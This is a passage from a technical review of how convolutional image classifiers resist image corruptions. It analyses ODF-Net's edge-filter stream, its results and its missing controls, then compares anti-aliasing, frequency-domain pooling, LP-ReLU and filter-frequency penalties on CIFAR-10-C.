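G_\theta=\cos\theta\,G_x+\sin\theta\,G_y
$$

Here $s$ is a column with the weights 1, 2 and 1, $d$ is a column with the weights 1, 0 and −1, and $\mathsf T$ turns a column into a row. $G_x$ is a three-by-three grid whose middle row is twice its top and bottom rows, and $G_y$ is the same grid with rows and columns exchanged. $G_x$ compares the pixels on the left with those on the right, so it responds to vertical edges. $G_y$ compares the pixels at the top with those at the bottom, so it responds to horizontal edges. The angle $\theta$ takes 16 values, 11.25 degrees apart. The filter weights stay fixed during training, and Patel and colleagues consider this important because it prevents the filters from becoming texture detectors.

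The stream takes the absolute value of each filter's response and divides it by its average over the whole image:

$$
e_\theta=|G_\theta * x_g|,\qquad \hat e_\theta=\frac{e_\theta}{\varepsilon+\operatorname{mean}(e_\theta)}
$$

The constant $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ only prevents division by zero.

Each of the 16 filters is a mixture of the same two filters. If the brightness at a pixel changes with strength $m$ in direction $\varphi$, the response at angle $\theta$ is $m\,|\cos(\theta-\varphi)|$. Before the division, then, all 16 numbers at a pixel depend only on $m$ and $\varphi$, the strength and direction of the local change in brightness. They don't represent outlines or objects, so any representation of shape has to come from later layers.

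The Sobel filters also smooth. For a wave with $u$ cycles across the image and $v$ cycles down it, the response of $G_x$ is proportional to

$$
\left|\sin\tfrac{2\pi u}{32}\right|\left(1+\cos\tfrac{2\pi v}{32}\right)
$$

The edge filters' response is zero for flat regions and for stripes that alternate with every pixel. It is largest at eight cycles across the image, a wavelength of four pixels. The filters therefore remove the average brightness and the very finest patterns, and they weaken patterns with very long wavelengths.

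### One diffusion step

The edge maps next pass through five "ShapeDiffusion" blocks: two at full resolution, two at half and one at a quarter. Each block begins with a fixed smoothing step that nudges every value towards its four neighbours:

$$
X'=X+\lambda\,(X_{\text{left}}+X_{\text{right}}+X_{\text{up}}+X_{\text{down}}-4X),\qquad \lambda=0.12
$$

The new value is 52% of the old one plus 12% of each neighbour. To find the effect on a wave, note that the left and right neighbours of any point on it add up to exactly $2\cos(2\pi u/32)$ times the value at the point itself, because $\cos(t+a)+\cos(t-a)=2\cos a\cos t$. The neighbours above and below add up to $2\cos(2\pi v/32)$ times that value. The step therefore leaves the wave's form alone and multiplies its size by

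$$
g(u,v)=1+\lambda\left(2\cos\tfrac{2\pi u}{32}+2\cos\tfrac{2\pi v}{32}-4\right)
$$

| Pattern on a 32 × 32 map | $(u,v)$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Flat region | (0, 0) | 1.00 |
| Stripes eight pixels apart | (4, 0) | 0.93 |
| Stripes four pixels apart | (8, 0) | 0.76 |
| Finest stripes | (16, 0) | 0.52 |
| Finest checkerboard | (16, 16) | 0.04 |

This is a low-pass filter, but gentler than the sharp cut-off that Yin and colleagues used. On independent noise, one step would keep $0.52^2+4\times0.12^2\approx 33\%$ of the energy, compared with 22% for theirs. Patel and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to stay within a stability limit of 0.25, above which the step would amplify some waves. Their value of 0.12 is also very close to 0.125, which would remove the finest checkerboard completely.

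The fixed step in ODF-Net's blocks has no preferred direction, so it blurs contours as much as it extends them. The blocks are described as spreading evidence along contours and closing gaps made by corruption, but any preference for continuing a line must come from the learned convolutions later in the block. The first of these convolutions directly follows the fixed step, with no nonlinearity in between, so the two together amount to one slightly larger filter that an ordinary network could also learn.

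The block then adds its original, unsmoothed input back:

$$
Y=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(F(X')+X\big)
$$

$F$ stands for the learned convolutions and their normalisation, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The smoothing step almost erases a checkerboard in $X'$, but $X$ still carries it at full strength. The colour stream has no fixed smoothing. So, unlike in the low-pass control, fine detail can still reach the classifier in ODF-Net. If smoothing explains ODF-Net's gain, it is because the network learned to rely on the smoothed features even though unsmoothed ones were also available.

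### Replacing the last stage

An ordinary ResNet has four stages, each working on a coarser map than the one before. ODF-Net removes the fourth. It joins the 8 × 8 maps from the third stage and the structural stream, passes them through a fusion head of two convolutions, then averages over the resulting map and classifies the image.

The fourth stage of ResNet-18 holds about 8.4 million of its 11.2 million parameters, so ODF-Net-18 is much smaller, at 4.2 million. It does almost the same amount of arithmetic, though, and its second stream adds about 23 layers, which cuts throughput on single images from 859 to 530 a second.

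ODF-Net therefore differs from its baseline in at least two ways. It has a structural stream, and its colour stream is shorter and has a different head. Based on the layer sizes that Patel and colleagues give, this head has about 0.9 million parameters, nearly twice as many as the structural stream.

### Results on four pairs of networks

Patel and colleagues trained each network three times from different random starting points, or seeds. Each run lasted 40 epochs (passes through the training images), with no flips, crops or other augmentation. Besides CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and its corrupted version, CIFAR-100-C.

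| Network and dataset | Clean, baseline | Clean, ODF-Net | Corrupted, baseline | Corrupted, ODF-Net | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.31 | 86.44 | 70.16 ± 1.20 | 75.97 ± 0.23 | +5.81 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 86.26 | 84.75 | 69.01 ± 0.90 | 74.83 ± 0.24 | +5.82 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 62.37 | 62.46 | 45.62 ± 0.19 | 47.94 ± 0.17 | +2.32 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 59.22 | 62.40 | 42.51 ± 1.00 | 48.69 ± 0.20 | +6.18 |

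The figures after ± are standard deviations across three seeds, which give only a rough estimate of the spread. But even the smallest gap in the table, relative to that spread, is almost five times the larger standard deviation, so luck with seeds is not a plausible explanation. The lead also grows as the corruptions become more severe.

In the last row, the larger ResNet-50 unexpectedly does worse than ResNet-18 on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images. ODF-Net-50 beats ResNet-50 by three points on clean images, and Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that the structural stream supplies useful information. But a large network trained on 50,000 unaugmented images may overfit, memorising its training set, and removing more than half of its parameters could reduce overfitting regardless of what replaced them. About half of ODF-Net-50's 6.18-point gain on corrupted images also appears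 on clean images, so the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images shrinks by only 3.0 points.

### Where the 5.8 points come from

The low-pass control of Yin and colleagues used a larger network and a different list of corruptions. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) provides a closer comparison. Modas trained a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs on low-pass-filtered CIFAR-10 images and tested it on the usual 15 corruptions. Average accuracy on these corruptions rose from 72.5% to 79.8%, a larger gain than ODF-Net's.

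| Corruption | ResNet-18 baseline (%) | ODF-Net-18 (%) | Change with ODF-Net | Change with low-pass training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 52.3 | 69.7 | +17.4 | +34.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 62.4 | 73.0 | +10.6 | +11.5 |
| Pixelation | 72.5 | 82.0 | +9.5 | +16.2 |
| Shot noise | 68.1 | 76.5 | +8.4 | +7.7 |
| Contrast | 64.1 | 71.2 | +7.1 | −7.3 |
| Impulse noise | 61.9 | 69.0 | +7.1 | +1.7 |
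| Motion blur | 67.4 | 73.7 | +6.3 | +9.8 |
| Zoom blur | 70.1 | 76.3 | +6.2 | +12.3 |
| Frost | 71.3 | 77.0 | +5.7 | +11.4 |
| Snow | 72.7 | 77.2 | +4.5 | +5.1 |
| Defocus blur | 75.3 | 79.3 | +4.0 | +7.3 |
| JPEG | 79.1 | 81.4 | +2.3 | +5.7 |
| Elastic | 75.3 | 77.2 | +1.9 | +4.8 |
| Brightness | 84.2 | 84.2 | 0.0 | −3.9 |
| Fog | 75.6 | 72.0 | −3.6 | −6.8 |
| Average | 70.2 | 76.0 | +5.8 | +7.3 |
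| Clean images | 86.3 | 86.4 | +0.1 | −3.3 |

The three noise corruptions, glass blur and pixelation account for 3.5 points of ODF-Net's 5.8-point gain over its baseline, or 61%. Adding the other blurs and JPEG compression brings the share to 82%. The remaining six corruptions contribute about one point.

The two columns of changes have a correlation of about 0.8 across the 15 corruptions. Leaving out only glass blur lowers it to about 0.6, and leaving out only contrast raises it to about 0.9. So a network that merely trained on smoothed pictures reproduces most of ODF-Net's pattern of strengths and weaknesses, with contrast as the main exception.

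Regrouping the corruptions doesn't distinguish ODF-Net from low-pass filtering either. Modas's low-pass network keeps 3.5 points of its 7.3-point gain over the nine groups, close to ODF-Net's 3.9. Yin and colleagues' filter kept only 0.3, partly because their list of corruptions omits frost, on which low-pass training gains 11 points. That ODF-Net's gain survives regrouping is therefore weaker evidence against smoothing than Yin and colleagues' experiment alone would suggest.

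ODF-Net improves on blur and noise without getting worse on contrast or clean images. Neither low-pass control does this, and some other architectures don't either. In experiments by Ranabhat and colleagues, a "push-pull" ResNet-18, whose filters subtract the response of an opposite filter, gained an average of 14 points on noise but lost 5.9 on fog, 4.1 on contrast and 2.2 on clean images.

Patel and colleagues argue that ODF-Net is weak on fog and brightness because these are broad, low-frequency changes that leave texture legible, so a network that relies on texture loses nothing and a structural stream has nothing to restore. This explanation fits those two corruptions but not contrast, which is just as low-frequency and on which ODF-Net gains as much as on impulse noise.

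### Could dividing by the mean explain contrast?

One part of the design predicts the contrast result without reference to shape. The argument below follows from Patel and colleagues' equations and from how the benchmark generates its images. They note that the normalised edge maps are independent of illumination, but they do not make or test this argument.

Lower contrast shrinks every pixel's distance from the average of its colour channel by a factor $k$. In YAMLE, a software library with a version of the benchmark's code adapted to several image sizes, $k$ runs from 0.75 at severity 1 to 0.15 at severity 5 for 32-pixel images. The weights of a Sobel filter add up to zero, so the average itself drops out and every response shrinks by the factor $k$. The average response shrinks by the same factor. Dividing one by the other gives

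$$
\hat e'_\theta=\frac{k\,e_\theta}{\varepsilon+k\operatorname{mean}(e_\theta)}\approx\hat e_\theta
$$

The structural stream therefore receives nearly the same edge maps from a washed-out photograph as from the original. Small differences arise at the image border, where the filter extends beyond the image, and from rounding, since severity 5 shrinks the full range of 256 brightness levels to about 39.

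Fog is different. The code adds a cloudy pattern to the image and then rescales the sum:

$$
x'=(x+a\,p)\,\frac{M}{M+a}
$$

Here $p$ is the pattern, $a$ its strength and $M$ the brightest value in the original. At severity 5, $a$ is 1.5, so a picture that contains pure white keeps only 40% of its contrast. The division corrects for this rescaling, but the pattern's own slopes and edges remain in the edge maps along with the object's.

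If the division matters, ODF-Net should do better on contrast than on fog. In all four pairs, the change on contrast exceeds the change on fog, by 3.8 to 12.2 points. In both low-pass controls, the change on fog is larger.

However, accuracy on contrast is still 15 points below clean accuracy, presumably because the colour stream has no such protection. In three of the four pairs, the gain on contrast is also smaller than the average gain, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 it is only 0.95 points, about the size of the seed noise.

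Another possible explanation is the structural stream's use of grey images. Modas trained another ResNet-18 on grey copies of the training images. Average corruption accuracy fell from 72.5% to 66.2%, so discarding colour does not improve robustness in general. However, accuracy on contrast rose from 76.1% to 78.4%, while accuracy on fog fell by 5.7 points. This is the same ordering as in ODF-Net, although the grey-image model uses no division.

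Evidence from other networks suggests that division of this kind can help. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) put fixed filters modelled on the visual system in front of a ResNet-18. They trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, with random scaling, rotation, shifts and flips, and used four seeds. Oriented filters alone raised average accuracy over the 15 corruptions from 22.0% to 24.3%. Adding a block before them that divides by local brightness and contrast raised it to 26.0%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.7 points. Accuracy on fog rose from 20.7% to 23.3% with the oriented filters, and to 25.3% with the added block. However, the added block also contains filters of its own, and Piper and colleagues say they have yet to study its components separately.

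In *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, Cirincione and colleagues (2022) added a division step to a similar network with fixed oriented filters. They report an 18% relative gain in robustness while keeping 99% of the clean accuracy. The 18% compares the whole network with an ordinary one, so it includes the effect of the filters as well as the division step.

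The number and position of the divisions may matter too. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks with Divisive normalization for image segmentation*, tested networks that divide street scenes into regions such as road and car. They scored the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. In heavy fog the score was 0.39 without division layers, 0.42 with one and 0.46 with four. In lighter fog, a single layer slightly lowered the score. They argue that fog mainly changes textures, which need normalising in deeper layers. ODF-Net divides only once, at the start, and uses a single number per filter for the whole image, which may be part of the reason it still does worse than its baseline on fog. The evidence for four layers is limited, since that network was also better in clear weather, and heavy fog lowered its score by 0.32, compared with 0.34 for the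 network with none.

### What the ablations isolate

Patel and colleagues tested several arrangements of the two streams on CIFAR-10-C with ResNet-18. Some use gating, in which the structural stream scales the colour stream's features up or down without passing its own features to the classifier. "Early" and "late" refer to the stage at which the streams interact.

| Arrangement | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
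|---|---|---|
| Full-depth ResNet-18 | 86.31 | 70.16 ± 1.20 |
| Late gating, no fusion | 86.71 | 72.01 ± 0.70 |
| Early gating, no fusion | 87.38 | 72.37 ± 0.87 |
| Early fusion | 87.33 | 74.59 ± 1.27 |
| Early fusion, late gating | 87.28 | 75.56 ± 0.58 |
| Late fusion, early gating | 86.46 | 75.60 ± 0.82 |
| Early fusion, early gating | 87.46 | 75.71 ± 0.33 |
| Late fusion (ODF-Net-18) | 86.44 | 75.97 ± 0.23 |
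| Late fusion, late gating | 86.45 | 76.56 ± 0.28 |

Networks with fusion do 3.6 to 4.0 points better than networks without it, a difference well beyond the seed noise. This is the best evidence that the structural stream contributes something. The evidence that late fusion beats early fusion is much weaker, because the 1.4-point gap is about the size of the standard deviation for early fusion, and adding a gate nearly closes it.

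Each of these variants combines the shortened colour stream with at least one other change, so none isolates the effect of shortening. The two without fusion come closest, and they score about two points above the full-depth baseline. If gating has no effect, shortening the network accounts for roughly two of the 5.8 points and fusion for the rest. But gating may well help or hurt. And if removing fusion also meant removing the fusion head, these two variants lost 0.9 million parameters of ordinary processing along with the edge information.

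The main problem, which Patel and colleagues acknowledge, is that they have not isolated the effect of shortening the network. They write that attributing the gain to structure requires a colour-only network with the same shortened trunk and head. Shortening could plausibly help by itself, but no experiment in the paper shows whether it does. One way it could help is that the final average covers 64 positions on an 8 × 8 map instead of 16 on a 4 × 4 one, which would dampen random disturbances more.

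The table also has no variant without the diffusion step, without the division or with different filters, so it can show that the second stream matters but not that orientation or diffusion does. Patel and colleagues compared these designs on CIFAR-10-C itself, so the corruptions are not strictly held out. This probably has little effect here, since all the fusion variants score within two points of each other and the main model isn't the best of them.

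A second kind of evidence concerns the networks' internal features. Patel and colleagues measured how similar the features of clean images are to those of the same images at severity 3, using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $A$ hold the features of the clean images and the rows of $B$ those of the corrupted ones, both with their averages subtracted, then

$$
\operatorname{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\lVert B^{\mathsf T}A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^{\mathsf T}A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^{\mathsf T}B\rVert_F}
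$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of features match up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It was higher for ODF-Net-18 than for ResNet-18 in the deeper layers, with the largest gap at the last layer before classification.

This agrees with the accuracy results but adds little to them. For the classifier's answers to stay correct, the features just before it would have to stay fairly stable, whatever the reason. A low-pass filter should also raise the score, since it makes blurred and sharp images more alike. The measurement comes from a single seed and compares the fourth stage of one network with the fusion head of another.

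### A baseline at 86%

The ResNet-18 baseline has a low accuracy on clean images, 86.3%. Modas's ordinary ResNet-18, trained for 100 epochs, reaches 95.0% on clean images and 74.0% on corrupted ones. On corrupted images, ODF-Net-18 is 5.8 points more accurate than its own baseline but only 2.0 points more accurate than Modas's network.

The comparison isn't a fair contest, because better training might improve ODF-Net as well. It does show how much depends on training:

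| Corruption | ResNet-18, Patel and colleagues | ODF-Net-18 | ResNet-18, Modas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 62.4 | 73.0 | 45.1 |
| Glass blur | 52.3 | 69.7 | 53.3 |
| Contrast | 64.1 | 71.2 | 76.3 |
| Fog | 75.6 | 72.0 | 89.0 |
| Brightness | 84.2 | 84.2 | 93.6 |

The better of the two ordinary ResNet-18s is 17 points less accurate than the other on Gaussian noise, perhaps because it has learned to use more fine detail, and 13 points more accurate on fog. Both differences are larger than those between ODF-Net and its baseline. The better ResNet-18 is also more accurate than ODF-Net on contrast, so ODF-Net's seven-point gain there may partly reflect a baseline that is unusually weak on contrast.

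The lack of flips and crops may contribute to low baselines, but it can't be the only cause, because Ranabhat and colleagues used both and still reached only 84.8% with a ResNet-18. Built-in filters tend to help most when a network has too little data to learn good ones, and leaving out augmentation makes that more likely. ODF-Net's gain could therefore shrink under ordinary training with augmentation.

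Patel and colleagues also kept, for each run, the version of the network with the highest accuracy on the clean test images. CIFAR-10-C uses the same photographs, so the choice of networks depended partly on the test set. They selected every model this way, and not directly for corruption accuracy, so the selection is unlikely to have produced a gap of nearly six points. It matters more for differences of a few tenths of a point, such as the one behind the claim that ODF-Net-18 fully preserves clean accuracy.

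### The missing controls

Several further training runs would separate the explanations. Each changes one thing and keeps the rest of the set-up.

| Control run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Shortened colour stream with the same fusion head, no structural stream | Whether removing the last stage is enough |
| The second stream receives a plain grey image, or a low-pass-filtered one, instead of edge maps | Whether any second view of the image would do |
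| Sixteen learned filters, or fixed random ones, instead of Sobel filters | Whether oriented edges matter |
| Diffusion strength $\lambda$ set to 0 | Whether the smoothing step matters |
| No division by the spatial mean | Whether the division produces the gain on contrast |
| An ordinary ResNet-18 whose input is divided by each image's own contrast | Whether normalisation helps without any edge filters |
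| An ordinary ResNet-18 with a low-pass filter at the front | How much smoothing alone gains under this training |
| Baseline and ODF-Net with flips, crops and longer training, choosing the final version on images set aside from the training set | Whether the gain survives a strong baseline |

Another test would need no training. The two streams don't interact until the fusion head, so a researcher could give the corrupted image to one stream and the clean image to the other. If the division between the streams works as the equations suggest, lowering the contrast of the structural stream's input should barely change the predictions, while lowering it for the colour stream should cause nearly all the errors. Repeating the test with glass blur and noise would show which stream fails on those corruptions.

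The first control in the table matters most. If the shortened colour stream with its head scored about 70%, like the baseline, the gain would have to come from the second stream, and the other runs could then show which part of that stream is responsible. If it scored 74% or 75%, very little of the gain could be attributed to structure.

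## Smoothing, anti-aliasing and sparsity built into the network

If smoothing explains most structural gains, then even designs very different from ODF-Net should gain most on blur and pixelation, gain less on noise, and lose accuracy on fog, contrast and clean images, as the low-pass control does. One of the designs below comes close to this pattern. Another gains mainly on noise and does worse on some kinds of blur, which would not be expected from smoothing alone.

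### How a fine pattern becomes a coarse one

The layers of a convolutional network output grids of numbers called feature maps. The network shrinks, or downsamples, these maps several times, usually by keeping every second value in each direction. Downsampling causes errors, called aliasing, when a map contains detail too fine for the smaller grid.

Keeping every second pixel can turn a fine stripe pattern into a flat area whose brightness depends on the pattern's position. For example, a row that alternates between dark and bright, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, becomes 0, 0, 0, 0. If the picture shifts by one pixel, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. Blurring the row first, by replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, turns every value into ½ (ignoring the ends), so both positions give the same result.

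The same thing happens to any wave that is too fast. On a row of 32 pixels reduced to 16, a wave with 13 cycles produces exactly the same samples as one with 3, because

$$
\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 13\cdot 2n}{32}=\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 3n}{16}
$$

for every whole number $n$. Later layers have no means of telling the two apart. So noise that began as fine detail can end up among the coarse features that the classifier relies on.

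Anti-aliasing removes high frequencies before downsampling. It is a form of smoothing, so its effect on noise follows from the same arithmetic as the low-pass control. Dropping every second value leaves the variance $\sigma^2$ of independent noise unchanged, but blurring first with the weights ¼, ½, ¼ in both directions reduces it to $(1/16+1/4+1/16)^2\approx 14\%$ of $\sigma^2$. Because anti-aliasing blurs inside the network rather than at the input, the layers before each downsampling step can still use fine detail.

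### Blur before downsampling

The early results come from ImageNet-C and matter here mainly as history. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, wanted a network's answer to stay the same when an object moves by a pixel or two. Max-pooling, a common way to shrink a feature map, keeps the largest value in each small window. Zhang split it into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding most of the results, and put a fixed blur between them. On the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ordinary max-pooling gives 0, 1, 0, 1 before a one-pixel shift and 1, 1, 1, 1 after it. With the blur, it gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it, so the shift changes the output much less.

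The five-weight version of this blur lowered the ImageNet-C error of a ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training from 60.6% to 58.1%. The error fell by 4 to 5 points on each noise and on pixelation, but by only about 1.4 points on average across the blurs. It also fell by 2.8 points on fog and 3.1 points on contrast, and clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points. By contrast, the low-pass filter that Yin and colleagues put in front of an ImageNet network raised the error on fog by 17 points. With a three-weight blur, though, the improvement on fog shrank to 0.2 points.

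On CIFAR-10, Zhang measured clean accuracy and consistency under shifts but not accuracy on corrupted images. The five-weight blur raised the clean accuracy of a VGG network (an older convolutional design) from 91.6% to 93.2% without augmentation, but lowered it slightly, from 93.4% to 93.1%, when the training images were randomly shifted. The built-in filter therefore partly substituted for augmentation, and ODF-Net's filters may do the same.

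*Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization* (Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2023) tested blur pooling on CIFAR-10-C as a comparison for its own method. The test used a ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR images, trained with flips and crops. With blur pooling, corruption accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.7% and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points, so the gap between the two barely changed. Two more elaborate versions, one with an adaptive blur and one based on wavelets, also scored slightly below the baseline. Blurring inside the network evidently does not guarantee a better score. A likely reason is that a 32-pixel image has little detail left to lose by the time the network shrinks it.

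### Filtering only where the network cannot

Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* that parts of a ResNet cannot learn to blur before downsampling. An ordinary network might learn to, since its convolutions can take any weights. But a ResNet also has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past a few layers and add it to their output. Where the map shrinks, the skip connection usually contains a convolution that processes each position separately. Such a convolution scales all frequencies equally, so training cannot turn it into a low-pass filter.

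Their ImageNet experiments support this reasoning, because the effect of blurring depended on where it was applied. A fixed filter on the shrinking skip connections alone raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.5% to 77.2%. A filter at the first convolution, whose seven-by-seven grid is large enough to learn smoothing, lowered accuracy slightly. Filters at every convolution lowered it to between 74.2% and 61.5%, depending on their width and number.

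The evidence on corruptions is weaker than the published comparison suggests. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) compares an anti-aliased network's mCE of 70.0 on ImageNet-C with a published ResNet-50's 76.7. But the 2020 paper reports an mCE of 71.4 for a ResNet-50 that Vasconcelos and colleagues trained themselves without added filters. Retraining the baseline therefore accounts for 5.3 of the 6.7 points and anti-aliasing for 1.4.

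That remainder is spread oddly across the corruptions. Normalised error fell by 7 points on frost, by 3 on glass blur and zoom blur, and by 1 on each type of noise. It didn't change on fog or contrast, and it rose by 2 on motion blur and 1 on pixelation. Frost accounts for over a third of the total improvement, yet no other filter placement lowered the error on frost by more than 2 points. The figures for each design come from a single run, chosen from three for its median clean accuracy, so the frost result may be partly luck.

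Vasconcelos and colleagues also removed one of 16 frequency bands at a time from clean test images. The anti-aliased network was more accurate than the baseline whichever band was missing. If it had only relied less on fine detail, it should have done better than the baseline without high frequencies and worse without low ones. However, it was already 0.4 points more accurate on intact images, so an even advantage across bands could also mean that it was a slightly better classifier overall.

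### Pooling in the frequency domain

A short blur only weakens the fast waves. FrequencyLowCut pooling (FLC) removes them exactly: it takes the Fourier transform of a feature map, keeps the block of slow waves that fits on the smaller grid, and transforms back. The sharp cut-off has a side effect called ringing, in which faint ripples appear beside edges. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, reduce the ripples by multiplying the transform by a smooth window before the cut:

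$$
H(n)=\alpha-(1-\alpha)\cos\frac{2\pi n}{N},\qquad \alpha=\tfrac{25}{46}
$$

$N$ is the width of the map, and $n$ indexes its frequencies, with the lowest in the middle. The window falls from 1 in the middle to 0.54 at the cut-off, which is a quarter of the way in from either end. The method, ASAP, therefore smooths more than FLC.

Grabinski and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10-C. They describe the training as clean and list no image augmentation in their settings. They averaged each result over five seeds.

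| Network | Clean, baseline | Clean, ASAP | Corrupted, baseline | Corrupted, FLC | Corrupted, ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 75.7 | 78.3 | 78.9 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 94.7 | 94.5 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.6 |

Three of the four networks gained about two to three points without losing clean accuracy. The low-pass control gained more but lost accuracy on clean images. Almost all of the benefit comes from FLC, since the window adds at most 0.6 points, about as much as results vary between seeds. In tests by Lukasik and colleagues, FLC added less, 0.4 to 1.6 points on three other networks.

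The paper gives only the average over corruptions, so we can't tell whether ASAP avoids the losses on fog and contrast. It also reports an increase from 40.8% to 50.8% on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, but the baseline used pretrained weights from a software library, while Grabinski and colleagues trained the ASAP version themselves. This makes the ten-point gap hard to interpret, because Vasconcelos and colleagues gained 5.3 points just by retraining.

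### Limiting large responses

Hossain and colleagues changed the activation function, the simple rule that a network applies to each number after a convolution. Their LP-ReLU works like the usual ReLU but compresses large positive numbers:

$$
F(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le 0\\ x & 0<x\le A\\ A+\alpha(x-A) & x>A\end{cases}
$$

With starting values of $A=6$ and $\alpha=0.05$, a response of 16 becomes 6.5. A second version has two thresholds and compresses responses mildly above the first and strongly above the second.

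The name "LP", for low-pass, is misleading because the function acts on each response separately and so cannot filter by spatial frequency. A faint checkerboard passes through unchanged, while a strong response to a broad, smooth shape is compressed. The link to noise is indirect. Hossain and colleagues found that noisy images produce more very large responses than clean ones, and that blurred images produce weaker responses.

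The paper's best result, 89.2% on 19 corruptions, combines the two-threshold version of LP-ReLU with an augmentation that randomly deletes frequency components, mostly high ones, from the training images. This augmentation is corruption-aware training and resembles training on low-pass-filtered images. The paper also reports results for LP-ReLU without the augmentation, so the two effects can be separated. The table gives results on the usual 15 corruptions for a WideResNet-40-2.

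| Corruption | ReLU (%) | Change with LP-ReLU | Further change with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 53.6 | +24.0 | +8.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.1 | +18.3 | +15.7 |
| Shot noise | 59.2 | +18.0 | +11.7 |
| Frost | 64.4 | +11.5 | +14.5 |
| JPEG | 75.8 | +8.7 | +9.7 |
| Glass blur | 47.8 | +5.6 | +25.2 |
| Snow | 73.3 | +4.6 | +11.4 |
| Fog | 81.7 | +3.9 | +5.6 |
| Brightness | 93.8 | +1.6 | −1.4 |
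| Contrast | 74.1 | +1.2 | +5.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.2 | +1.0 | +9.0 |
| Pixelation | 73.6 | −0.2 | +18.3 |
| Elastic | 81.3 | −1.4 | +10.6 |
| Zoom blur | 80.6 | −2.1 | +13.1 |
| Defocus blur | 88.1 | −7.8 | +14.2 |
| Average | 71.9 | +5.8 | +11.4 |
| Clean images | 96.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The LP-ReLU activation function helps greatly on noise but hardly at all on blur and pixelation. The augmentation supplies the gains on blur, which are largest on glass blur, as in the low-pass control. So LP-ReLU alone does something different from smoothing. When similar corruptions are combined into nine groups, it keeps 5.5 points of its 5.8-point gain, more than either ODF-Net or the low-pass networks kept, and it doesn't lose accuracy on fog, contrast or clean images.

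Compression plausibly helps by limiting the effect of a few extreme responses. This would fit the large gain on impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, and perhaps also the gains on frost and on spatter (12 points), which cover parts of the picture with bright or dark patches. Averaging an extreme pixel with its neighbours only spreads the error, which may be why Modas's low-pass training barely helped on impulse noise.

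There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Clipping large responses completely (setting $\alpha$ to zero) raised the average over 19 corruptions by only 0.5 points, compared with 6.8 for the two-threshold LP-ReLU. If the gain came only from limiting extreme responses, clipping should have done much better. Hossain and colleagues argue that complete clipping makes training harder because a flat function passes no error signal back, so some of LP-ReLU's advantage over clipping may come from better training. The blur results are also inconsistent, since LP-ReLU loses 7.8 points on defocus blur but gains 4.3 on Gaussian blur, a very similar corruption. Finally, the score for ordinary ReLU with the augmentation is 79.1% in one table and 77.1% in another.

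The CIFAR-10-C corruptions weren't held out from LP-ReLU's design, either. Hossain and colleagues used responses to CIFAR-10-C images to guide the starting values of the thresholds, and CIFAR-10-C accuracy to set the starting strength of the second compression. Training then adjusts these values, so the leak is probably small.

### Penalising fine filters

Instead of adding a filter, Lukasik and colleagues discourage the network from learning filters that respond to fine detail. They write each small grid of weights as a mixture of fixed cosine patterns, from a flat one to the finest checkerboard. A three-by-three filter needs nine patterns, and this rewriting doesn't restrict what the filter can do. They then add a penalty to the training objective:

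$$
\lambda\sum_{\text{filters}}\Big(\tfrac{k}{2}\,\lVert C_{\text{fine}}\rVert+\max\{\lVert C_{\text{next}}\rVert-\lVert C_{\text{flat}}\rVert,\,0\}\Big)
$$

Here $k$ is the filter's width, and each $C$ records how much of certain patterns the filter contains. The $\lVert C_{\text{fine}}\rVert$ term penalizes the finest patterns. The other term applies only when the patterns next to the flat one outweigh it. By default the penalty covers the first third of the layers. The idea came from adversarially trained networks. Lukasik and colleagues found that the early filters in these networks favour low frequencies from early in training.

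They call the result "native robustness", meaning robustness learned from ordinary training data. The only augmentations were flips and crops, so this is clean training in the usual sense. On ResNet-20, corruption accuracy rose from 68.0% to 74.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.5%. Corruption accuracy rose by 4.3 points on ResNet-9, a wider network with fewer layers, and by 4.1 points on EfficientNet-B0, while clean accuracy fell by 1.2 and 1.4 points respectively. These figures are averages over five runs at the best of several penalty settings.

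In the ablation, rewriting the filters as cosine patterns without the penalty gave ResNet-20 67.5%, slightly less than the baseline, so the whole gain must come from the penalty. The penalty also beat every kind of anti-aliased pooling in the same experiment by at least five points. A network can evidently benefit considerably from learning smoother filters even when fixed blurs don't help it.

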